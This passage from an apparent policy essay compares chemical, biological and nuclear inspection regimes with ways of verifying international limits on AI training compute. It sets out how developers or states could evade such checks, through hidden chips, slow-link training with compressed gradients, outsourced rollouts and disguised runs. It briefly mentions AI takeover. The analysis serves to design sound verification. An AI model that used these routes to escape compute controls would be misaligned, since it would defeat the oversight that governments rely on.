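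Rosenberg also points out that American drug plants already admitted more intrusive inspectors, from the Food and Drug Administration and from countries that import American medicines, which shows that a plant can keep running during inspections. But a company admits those inspectors to sell its drugs, whereas an arms inspector offers nothing in return and may come from a rival's country. According to a British paper that Pearson quotes, industry strongly preferred full-time professional inspectors for this reason. An organisation with no permanent staff would have to borrow experts, who tend to work for the drug plant's competitors.

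Some people in the American industry thought the draft asked too little. The Henry L. Stimson Center in Washington brought together specialists from drug companies and other fields to work out how they would inspect a plant, and after these exercises it criticised the protocol as weak. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau 2002) mentions criticism of this kind from independent institutes in Washington. Amy Smithson, who had run the project, later continued it at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In its report (CSIS 2004), drug-industry experts drew up detailed plans for trial inspections that balanced the inspectors' needs against the protection of company information. People who knew which secrets a plant holds therefore thought the problem was worth testing, but their plans don't show whether such inspections would work.

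A few American companies had already received inspectors from a rival state. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States issued the trilateral statement to settle doubts about whether Russia had ended the Soviet biological weapons programme. Each country could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as it respected proprietary information. British and American teams went to Russia in 1993 and 1994. In early 1994 a Russian team visited sites in the United States, including Pfizer sites in Indiana and Connecticut. The Indiana plant was a natural choice because the US government had built it during the Second World War to fill anthrax bombs.

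These terms were much harsher than anything in the later protocol, but the governments published little about the visits, so outsiders can't tell what the Russians learned about Pfizer's processes. The arrangement broke down over the rules for visiting military sites. In an earlier exchange, Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, toured American sites in December 1991 and saw no sign of a weapons programme. He later described pressure at home to report that there was one. Covering the equipment would not have prevented a false report of this kind.

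### How inspectors work in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, provides far more evidence than the trials do. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules, according to how useful they are as weapons and how widely industry uses them, and it also covers many plants that make other organic chemicals. Inspectors get the freest access where there is least legitimate business to disturb. Pearson sets out the thresholds and rights of access:

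| Plants that handle | Inspections start at | What inspectors may see |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents such as sarin or ricin | 100 grams | The whole declared facility |
| Schedule 2: chemicals close to a weapon, with limited commercial use | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | Specified areas of the declared plant; elsewhere on the site, managed access or whatever is needed to clear up a question |
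| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | 200 tonnes | Specified areas of the declared plant; elsewhere, only what the host agrees to |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | The site, with managed access inside the plant |

Each year, a company tells its government what chemicals it made or used, and the government passes this on to the OPCW. For a Schedule 2 plant, the OPCW and the government normally negotiate a facility agreement that sets where inspectors may go and what records they may read. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection, or five days for the less sensitive kinds of plant. After the managers brief them, they tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

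Managed access begins when inspectors want to see something the company considers secret. Suppose they want to know what a reactor makes, and the company wants to hide the catalyst and operating temperature. The company can cover the gauges and labels, and show delivery records with customer names and prices blacked out. If that doesn't answer the question, the inspectors can ask for a sample. Their instrument can run in a "blinded" mode, in which its software compares the sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and reports only matches. The inspectors learn whether the reactor contains a listed chemical, but not what else is in it. During a challenge inspection, a host that withholds something must try to answer the inspectors' question another way, as in the bioweapons draft.

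The treaty also protects information after an inspection ends. The OPCW classifies what it receives at three levels and restricts each document to staff who need it. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave the job, and a special commission settles disputes over alleged breaches. Governments can also refuse to admit particular inspectors, and sites can keep their most sensitive papers on the premises, where inspectors read them without taking copies. The chemical industry helped write these rules, and the bioweapons negotiators then copied them into their own draft.

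### The record since 1997

The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015, as Diplomat Magazine (2015) reported. It planned 241 inspections a year for a long time, carried out fewer during the pandemic, and planned 200 for each of 2024 and 2025. The total by the end of 2026 is therefore probably about 5,000. India alone had received 383 by June 2024, according to NACWC, its national authority for the treaty. Indian law makes it an offence to refuse or obstruct an inspection.

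No inspector is publicly known to have passed a company's secrets to a competitor. A leak could have gone unnoticed, since a company may never learn how a rival improved its process. But after thousands of visits, the industry would probably have complained about a serious pattern of leaks. In testimony to Congress in September 2000, quoted by Rosenberg, Mahley said that experience with the CWC had shown that inspectors could adequately protect confidential information, and that he was confident biological sites could have equal protection by the time a protocol was in place. Ten months later, he told the negotiators in Geneva that the protocol would put such information at risk.

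The OPCW has had other security failures. In April 2018 the Dutch government expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them beside the organisation's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. In 2020 an investigation found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality in a dispute over an alleged chemical attack in Syria. Neither case is known to have exposed a company's secrets, but they show that an organisation that collects sensitive information becomes a target, and that determined staff can break its rules.

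The CWC has a stronger measure for serious suspicions, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, so the accuser needs much less support than under the bioweapons draft. The host gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can then dispute the site's boundary, and up to 108 hours may pass before the inspectors get inside, though they can watch the exits and check departing vehicles in the meantime. Once inside, they have 84 hours to inspect the site under managed access.

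No state has requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's nearly thirty years. Rosenberg noted in 2001 that there had been none in the first four. A government that requests one makes a public accusation, may have to reveal the source of its suspicion, looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a challenge in return. The good record on secrecy therefore comes entirely from visits to declared sites, mostly run by companies with no reason to hide a weapon. Nobody knows how managed access would work at a secret military laboratory whose owner was determined to reveal nothing.

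In the 1998 law that put the treaty into effect, Congress allowed the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending American samples to laboratories abroad. The United States, one of the treaty's most important members, therefore accepted inspections of its industry but did not fully accept challenge inspections, which would matter most in a crisis.

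### Why chemicals were easier than microbes

Chemical plants are easier to recognise and list than biological ones, and inspectors' questions about them are easier to answer. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, so the treaty can set thresholds by weight, and inspectors can compare what went into a plant with what came out. A company would struggle to explain ten missing tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient. Amounts mean little with microbes, so the British paper that Pearson quotes warned against "bean counting" and said that inspectors would have to judge whether a site's account of its work was plausible. Inspectors need to see much more of the work to make that judgement, including more of what the company would like to keep secret.

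Laboratory tests for chemical weapons also protect company secrets better than tests for biological weapons. A chemist can test a sample for sarin without learning anything about the company's product, but a test for a weapons strain may also identify the company's own strain.

However, the difference is smaller than American officials suggested in 2001. The CWC also covers toxins, which are poisons made by living things, such as ricin and saxitoxin. Rosenberg adds that industry makes most medicines by chemical synthesis, so drug plants that produce enough can come under the CWC. Some of the companies that objected to the biological protocol already had sites open to chemical inspectors.

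### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Secrets are much harder to protect when inspecting nuclear weapons. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle a thousand warheads each. Inspectors must check that the objects entering the dismantling plant are real warheads, since a country could hand over dummies and keep the weapons. Radiation measurements can show this, but a detailed measurement also reveals the weapon's materials and their arrangement. The owner wants to keep that information from its rival, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it from helping countries without nuclear weapons acquire them.

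Engineers responded with the information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result. In a typical design, the container with the warhead stands next to a radiation detector inside a shielded cabinet. A small computer in the cabinet analyses the signal and checks a few attributes the parties have agreed on, such as whether plutonium is present, whether it is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than a certain mass of it. A green light comes on if every check passes, and a red one if any fails. The computer then erases the data. American laboratories demonstrated a system of this kind to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in August 2000.

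An attribute test can confirm that a box contains enough weapons plutonium, but a lump of plutonium would also pass. Inspectors can instead compare the object with a warhead that everyone accepts as genuine. This test can be stronger, but the device has to hold a detailed measurement of the genuine warhead, which is what the owner most wants to protect.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way around this in *Nature*. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. To illustrate with marbles, suppose the owner of two cups wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles, say 37, without revealing the number. In private, the owner puts 63 marbles into each of two bags. The inspector decides which cup goes with which bag, pours each pair together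 and counts the marbles. Each total is 100, as it would be whatever the secret number was, so the inspector learns only that the cups match.

If the cups held 37 and 30, a cheating owner would have to prepare bags of 63 and 70 and hope that the inspector matched each bag to the right cup, a one in two chance. A wrong match gives totals of 107 and 93, which exposes the fraud. The owner's chance of escaping detection falls to one in 32 after five rounds with fresh bags, and to about one in a thousand after ten.

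The real version uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam passes through the warhead into a grid of detectors, and fewer neutrons reach the detectors behind thicker or denser parts. The counts would normally form a shadow picture of the design, so the owner secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of that picture. A genuine warhead then brings every detector up to the same total, leaving the picture blank. The inspector chooses at random which set of detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test.

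Neutron counts vary by chance, and Glaser, Barak and Goldston had to make sure that this variation revealed nothing either. Let *m* be the expected number of neutrons reaching a detector behind a genuine warhead, and *N* the agreed total. The neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the owner draws the preload from another Poisson distribution with mean *N* − *m*. The sum is then Poisson with mean *N*, and neither its average nor its spread depends on *m*. If *N* is 10,000, the standard deviation is 100, so honest readings will mostly fall within a few hundred of 10,000. A fake that let through 500 extra neutrons at some point would stand out.

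In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston showed in a laboratory that the method could distinguish different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. Inspectors have never used it, or any other information barrier, to check a warhead under an arms control treaty. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors counted the covered warheads on each other's missiles. They used neutron detectors only to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

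### A device that both sides can trust

Both sides have to trust the device that shows the green light. The owner has to be sure that it contains no hidden memory or transmitter that would carry the measurement to the inspector, a check specialists call certification. The inspector has to be sure that it really measures the object and has no secret switch that turns the light green, which is called authentication. Either side could satisfy itself by building the device and keeping it under guard, but then the other side would have no reason to trust it.

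It helps if both sides build the information barrier together. Britain and Norway, which have worked on warhead verification since 2007, developed one jointly, with the design open to both. But agreeing on a design doesn't prove that the machine used in an inspection follows it. Suppose the parties make 20 copies. The warhead's owner may take some apart to look for transmitters, and the inspector may choose at random which copy to use and which to take home for examination. The inspector will probably find a tampered copy if the owner has altered most of them, and probably won't use the tampered copy if there is only one.

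This works only if nobody changes a copy after the choice. The chosen device has to go into the owner's secure building, often with a last check by the owner's security staff. Once it has measured a warhead, the owner will not let it leave, because it may have kept some trace of the secret. So the inspector can examine the 19 unused devices but not the one that took the measurement. Seals and cameras can guard the chosen device between selection and use, but one side made them too, and the other may have handled them.

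Modern electronics make this worse, because a chip can hide a malicious circuit among millions of harmless ones. Moritz Kütt and Glaser therefore built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. Nobody in the 1970s could have added a circuit to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later, and the chip's circuits are large enough to examine under a microscope. This approach suits a job that needs little computing, but it doesn't work for AI chips, which are new and far more complicated.

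The zero-knowledge method removes part of the problem because its detectors can work without electronics. They contain tiny droplets in a gel, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. After an honest measurement they hold only the agreed total, so the inspector can take them away and study them, which is impossible with a computer that has processed the secret data. But the preloads are still secret before the measurement, and a warhead slightly out of place would leave part of its outline in the result. The inspector also has to believe that the reference warhead is genuine. One suggestion is to take it at random from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies, and to guard it from then on. Each side would still depend on seals, cameras and guards, though for a simpler object than a computer.

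### What remains of the 2001 objections

The objection about business secrets is the weakest. The trials were cooperative, but the thousands of chemical inspections were real, and no company is publicly known to have lost a trade secret through them. Some risk remains for biological companies, because their strains are easier to copy than a chemical process. The draft addressed this by keeping inspectors away from samples. The safeguards also made the visits less useful. The CWC record shows that inspectors can protect secrets while checking a declared chemical plant, but it doesn't prove that they could have learned enough in a vaccine plant without samples.

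There is much less evidence on protecting national security secrets. Some governments have voluntarily opened biodefence sites. SIPRI's *Increasing Transparency in Biodefence* (2016) describes how Germany invited other members of the bioweapons treaty to its main military medical laboratory in 2016. France had proposed in 2011 that members review one another's compliance, and UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024) notes that such reviews can include visits. But the host decides whether to take part and what to show, and the countries that volunteer probably have the least to hide. The work on warheads is more promising because it assumes that the parties are enemies. It suggests that a rival can check a narrow fact about a very secret object, but governments have not yet relied on such checks.

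The criticism that inspections would not catch cheats still largely holds. By 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared chemical stockpiles, 72,304 tonnes of agents, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But OPCW (2026) reports that new information further supports its earlier conclusion that the former Syrian government withheld the extent of its programme. Its teams visited eight suspicious undeclared sites in November 2025 and January 2026 with officials of the new government. Inspectors had found gaps in Syria's declarations years earlier, but they got this kind of help only after the government changed.

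UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s were far more intensive than any voluntary treaty would allow. Pearson reports that UN teams monitored 86 biological sites there and made more than 150 visits in six months, more than the protocol would have allowed worldwide in a year. Yet in 1997 they were still finding places with relevant equipment that Iraq had failed to declare.

Supporters of the protocol did not claim that it would catch every violator. Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who argued that visits would push a weapons programme out of commercial plants, where it could pass for normal business, and into secret ones. Someone would still have to find the secret sites, and under the chemical treaty that has depended on intelligence services, defectors and, in Syria, the fall of the government.

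## Writing a limit on training that can be checked

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets its limits in kilograms and tonnes, which inspectors can compare with a plant's records. The bioweapons treaty instead bans work according to its purpose, which can't be measured. An AI agreement could use either kind of rule, and the choice would decide much of what developers had to reveal.

### Five kinds of rule

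Most proposals use one of these five rules or combine several:

| Rule | What the verifier needs to know | What that could expose |
|---|---|---|
| No training on certain chips | Where those chips are, and that their hardware or wiring prevents training | The layout of the data centre |
| No training run above a set amount of compute | How many chips worked on each job, and for how long | The size and timing of runs |
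| No more than a set share of compute for research | What every job on every chip was for | Research plans and customer volumes |
| No use of a model that has not passed agreed tests | The test results, and which model every chip is running | The model's strengths and weaknesses |
| No training on certain data or with certain methods | What the data and the code contain | The data and methods themselves |

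The rules lower in the table address the dangers that worry governments more directly, but they also require more disclosure. For example, an agreement might forbid training on instructions for making viruses more infectious. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions rules on data and algorithms alongside limits on compute. Few companies would let a rival's inspectors use the paper's methods for inspecting developers, which include interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews.

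A rule about tested models is hard to check for a different reason. The verifier has to be sure that the developer goes on to use the same model that passed the test. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the tests in a protected part of the processor that accepts only code both sides have approved. But keeping track of every copy of a model means monitoring all inference, which they consider difficult. The tests may also miss something. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 *Summary* of the paper says that AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

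AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a related rule that needs no test. Companies could use an AI model in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A model's age is easier to establish than its safety, but auditors would still have to examine what newer models were doing and decide whether it counted as research.

A company could use hidden chips to evade almost any of these rules. Lifland argues that even a rule that doesn't mention compute, such as a delay before a company uses a new model internally, needs a full account of the company's chips, because the company could otherwise break it using unmonitored chips.

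The simplest rule would be to shut down all data centres. The blogger David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools aren't ready. A shutdown would reveal very few secrets, but customers would also lose their AI services.

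### A cap of 10^26 FLOP

A cap on compute per run looks like the easiest rule to put into numbers. Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP, and each chip can do 10^15 FLOP a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips in a training run spend a lot of time waiting for data and for one another, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so one chip does

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

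The whole run therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days. With 100,000 chips it takes 29 days, with 10,000 chips about nine and a half months, and with 1,000 chips nearly eight years.

Leading developers passed 10^26 FLOP some time ago. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A cap of 10^26 would therefore forbid runs of a size that companies have already completed, while a cap well above the largest run would not restrict anyone for about a year.

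Outsiders can't always tell whether a model exceeds the cap. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but calls the figure speculative and gives a likely range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The cap falls in the middle of that range, so determining whether the model exceeded it would require records from the developer.

The companies also have far more chips than one such run requires. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. The 100,000 chips in the example would be less than 6% of OpenAI's total. If all of OpenAI's chips could have worked on the run together, they would have finished it in under two days.

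The unit of the limit also affects how much a developer must reveal. A verifier can't count FLOP exactly without knowing how efficiently the developer uses its chips, which is a commercial secret. A cap in chip-days would avoid this, since the verifier would only need to know which chips were used for the run and for how long. But such a cap would favour the most efficient developers, who could do more within the limit, and the parties would have to agree how many H100s each newer chip would count as.

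### When serving a model is part of training it

Both kinds of cap assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a training run. MIRI points out that most chips that run AI models can also train them. An operator can switch between running and training models by loading different software, and the two tasks increasingly overlap.

Much of the overlap comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing these attempts, called rollouts, is inference and can take most of the compute. When the model writes a computer program in a rollout, it uses the chip in much the same way as when it writes one for a customer. Dean and Larsen list rollouts under internal inference in their scheme for classifying compute.

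Suppose a developer spends 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP training a model on text, 1.2 × 10^26 on rollouts, and 0.1 × 10^26 adjusting the weights afterwards. If the cap covers only the steps that change the weights, the total is 0.9 × 10^26 and the run is legal. If it also covers the rollouts, the total is 2.1 × 10^26, more than twice the limit. The broader definition is sensible, but the verifier must then find out which inference was used for training.

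Some of that inference may take place at another company. AI Futures Project warns that a developer could have an outside firm generate and grade training data, then buy the results. It proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' conversations. That would prohibit the workaround, but the limit on compute would then depend on someone checking where the training data came from.

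Even a well-defined cap may not stay effective. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that governance through training thresholds will stop working if developers get better results mainly from extra inference. Bigger training runs no longer seem to be the only way to improve models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI broke with its habit of making each GPT model roughly a hundred times larger than the last. On the old trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its initial training alone.

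Better algorithms also make a cap less effective over time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe how the cost of training a model to a given performance falls over time, which lets more developers reach that performance. Suppose the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP by using about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which 3,000 chips could perform in three and a half months. The parties could lower the cap every year, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

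### AI and biology compared

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 arms technologies to explain why some dual-use technologies, those with both peaceful and military uses, have working inspections and others don't. It looks at how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and the more widely the technology is used, the more that access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

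The record is worst where both problems occur together, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". It includes cyber weapons, drones and biotechnology since 1953. The only arms control agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Nuclear inspections, by contrast, reveal little about the rest of a country's forces or industry, which is partly why states have accepted them. Inspectors still have to go inside enrichment plants, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

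Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, as biology does, and think attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Any sign of a military purpose would be deep in the code, and states would refuse to show the code for fear of revealing much else.

This is a good argument against a treaty that restricts only military AI. It applies less to a training cap, which would cover an army's run and a company's equally. The verifier would need to recognise a large training run, whoever it was for. That is easier than detecting a biological weapons programme, which may need only a small starter culture and a few fermenters, because a run of 10^26 FLOP takes millions of chip-days. An AI agreement could therefore limit the amount of computation, much as the chemical treaty uses tonnes. But checking that amount could still expose commercial secrets.

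Two uses that look alike can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could tell them apart from above, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections. The two countries then agreed limits on the missiles.

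The silos were meant to protect missiles from attack and helped arms control only by accident, but with AI, states could create a visible difference deliberately. Vaynman and Volpe propose this for military systems in a later essay in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Leading states and companies would form a cartel that enforces common standards, such as distinct hardware for military AI. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to lucrative markets. The same approach could separate chips used to serve customers from chips used for training.

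### Limiting the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting training by dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow connection to everything outside. When thousands of chips train a model together, each group works on different examples and calculates how the weights should change. The groups have to combine these proposed changes, called gradients, before the next training step, so an enormous amount of data moves between them. Serving customers needs much less, because only the text of questions and answers enters and leaves each group.

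By a rough calculation, a model with a trillion weights produces two terabytes of gradients in each training step, at two bytes per weight. A connection that carries one megabyte a second would need 23 days to send them, and training takes many thousands of steps. The same connection could carry about 250,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at four bytes each, which is probably plenty for 128 chips serving customers. A group of 128 chips training alone would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

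The inspectors would have to count the chips, check the cables, and make sure nobody added a faster connection later. They would not need to see any code, data or weights. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. This limit seems to require the least disclosure of any limit on training that lets data centres keep operating.

It would be less secure against a developer that redesigned its training to suit slow links. If the groups worked separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges and compressed their gradients a thousandfold, each exchange would take 33 minutes instead of 23 days. An agreement would give cheats a reason to develop this method, even if nobody has yet trained a leading model this way. Some developers already spread their runs over several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*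 names GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as models trained across multiple clusters, though presumably with much faster connections.

Reinforcement learning creates another gap. Rollouts are text, so a group of chips could produce them and send them through the slow connection to a training cluster elsewhere. The developer would have to keep sending new weights back, and the slow connection would hinder this. But a service that analyses customers' videos needs a fast connection for incoming data, and that connection could carry weights too.

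MIRI would prefer chips that can only do inference. Several companies sell chips specialised for it, and these would probably be inefficient at the initial stage of training, if they worked at all. A determined state might train on them anyway, so MIRI wants chips that designers have deliberately made incapable of training. Even with such chips, an agreement would still have to deal with the existing stock of general-purpose chips.

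Cheats might also spread a forbidden run over data centres too small to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart give a data centre with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could take part. Twenty of these would have as many chips as the large cluster in the earlier calculation, and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days if their connections were good enough. An agreement that exempted small sites would therefore need to limit both their size and the connections between them.

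### Publishing how companies divide their compute

Link limits suit chips used only to serve customers. Developers will want other chips for research, and a cap on single training runs would not restrict much of that research. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and a smaller part to final training runs. Lifland argues that if an agreement only delays training runs, companies will keep finding better algorithms. Those algorithms could produce a sudden jump in capabilities once training resumed, or a rival could steal them.

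Dean and Larsen therefore propose limiting the share of compute used to make AI more capable. Their November 2026 plan starts with the log of all computing jobs. The log would link each research job to any jobs it started. For each customer request, the log would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and, unless the customer had a no-storage agreement, the transcript. Staff and AI systems would then sort the jobs by whether they helped improve capabilities.

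The company would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Each report would include an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company with no limits, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% serves customers but also produces material for training. The rest goes to other research and misuse detection, or is idle.

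They would cap capabilities work at 15% and roughly estimate that, from January 2027, this would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration as AI improves AI) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

The public would see only a few percentages and project descriptions, but the auditor would see nearly everything. That may be acceptable when the auditor is a domestic firm that the company can sue, but it would be much harder to accept if the auditors were a foreign government's inspectors.

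The auditor would also have to judge what each job was for. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research has no crisp definition, and an experiment meant to make a model safer may also make it more useful. The bioweapons treaty has the same problem. For safety research, AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish their results and most of their code, so that any capabilities improvement hidden there would go to competitors too. The verifier would no longer have to judge a company's motives, but the company would give up some secrets to everyone. AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and concedes that companies may keep their best methods out of published work, which would make the safety research less relevant.

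Dean and Larsen's estimate of a 6% error assumes robust auditing. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might actually be using 21%. That would be two-fifths more than the rule allowed, but still far less than the 64% in the example. A cap on the share could therefore slow the company down even with an error of this size.

The same error would ruin a cap on single runs. In a company with a million chips like those in the earlier calculation, 6% is 60,000 chips, and

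2.9 million chip-days ÷ 60,000 chips ≈ 48 days.

A company could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in less than seven weeks without exceeding the margin of error. With as many chips as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the run would take about four weeks.

This is a worst case because it assumes the whole error is one hidden job. Honest mistakes would be spread over thousands of small jobs, and an auditor is more likely to notice 60,000 chips working together for weeks. But a cheating company would try to disguise the hidden run as ordinary work, such as customer traffic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, will not be enough.

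Epoch AI considers training runs longer than about nine months uneconomic. About 10,700 chips could complete the run in that time, so an auditor would have to account for roughly 99% of the million declared chips to rule it out. A government that cared more about secrecy than cost could use fewer chips over a longer period. It could also use chips it had never declared, which would not be among the million.

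## Counting the chips and finding hidden ones

Undeclared chips would escape every other check in an agreement. A chip can sign reports about its work only for a verifier who knows the chip exists, and a device that copies network traffic covers only the cables it is attached to. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task. The verifier must account for the use of every known data centre, then establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips that could be used to break the rules.

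### From the factory to the scrapheap

The accounts would follow each chip through its life, and each entry would need a match in someone else's records:

| Stage | What the owner or maker declares | What the verifier can compare it with | How chips could drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Working chips from each factory | Silicon wafers used, and purchases of the special memory that AI chips need | The factory records good chips as defective |
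| Sale | Buyer and serial numbers | The buyer's own declaration, customs records | A front company buys the chips and passes them on |
| Installation | Site and starting date | Orders for servers, cooling and power | The chips stay in a warehouse or go to another site |
| Site inventory | Every chip in the building | Inspection of a random sample | The owner shows the same chips at two sites |
| Scrapping | Serial numbers of dead chips | Destruction in front of a witness | The owner reports working chips as scrap |

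An owner's stock at the end of the year should equal the stock at the start, plus deliveries, minus sales and scrap. A company that starts with 200,000 chips, buys 60,000, sells 15,000 and scraps 5,000 should have 240,000. If inspectors find only 232,000, the company has to explain the missing 8,000.

Comparing two countries' trade records has already revealed a gap in the chip trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because countries often classify the same goods differently, but it gave investigators a place to look.

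The sale is probably the weakest stage, because a serial number on an invoice doesn't show who controls the buyer. Chris McGuire describes an example in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). In late 2023, three weeks after the United States banned sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, a new Singaporean firm took over a company called Megaspeed. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and almost no money. It then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. American investigators suspect that some went to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia reportedly put the company on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

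### How many missing chips would matter

The accounts don't have to be perfect, but they have to be good enough to reveal a gap that someone could use. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million days of work by one H100 chip, on the assumptions used earlier for the cap. Spread over a year, that is

2.9 million chip-days ÷ 365 days ≈ 7,900 chips.

A hidden cluster of about 8,000 H100s could therefore reach the cap in a year. Newer chips are several times faster, so fewer would be needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a similar threshold for plutonium. It treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb, and designs its accounting to detect the loss of that much.

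For a country with two million declared chips, 8,000 is 0.4% of the stock. Inspectors would not have to look at all two million to notice. They could choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 0.4% were missing, a sample of 750 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.996^750 ≈ 95%.

The inspectors would need to see the chosen chips quickly, before the owner could bring replacements from elsewhere, and they would need a way to recognise false serial numbers. They would also have to allow for innocent discrepancies, such as a faulty chip that has gone back to the factory. The numbers are still encouraging, and no bioweapons inspector could have done anything comparable. But sampling from the list cannot detect chips that were never on it.

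### Known makers, unknown stock

Chips, unlike microbes, don't reproduce, so a stolen stock can't grow without more chips from one of the few factories that make them. Power use also helps in finding hidden chips. With servers and cooling, an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so 8,000 would draw about 11 megawatts day and night.

Chips that have already been sold are harder to account for. Companies bought AI chips for years without reporting serial numbers to an international register, so the opening inventory would have to rely on old sales records. Many of those chips passed through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reached a user. Front companies can also hide the real buyer from the chipmaker. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts the allegation that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, obtained about two million chips from TSMC through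 such companies.

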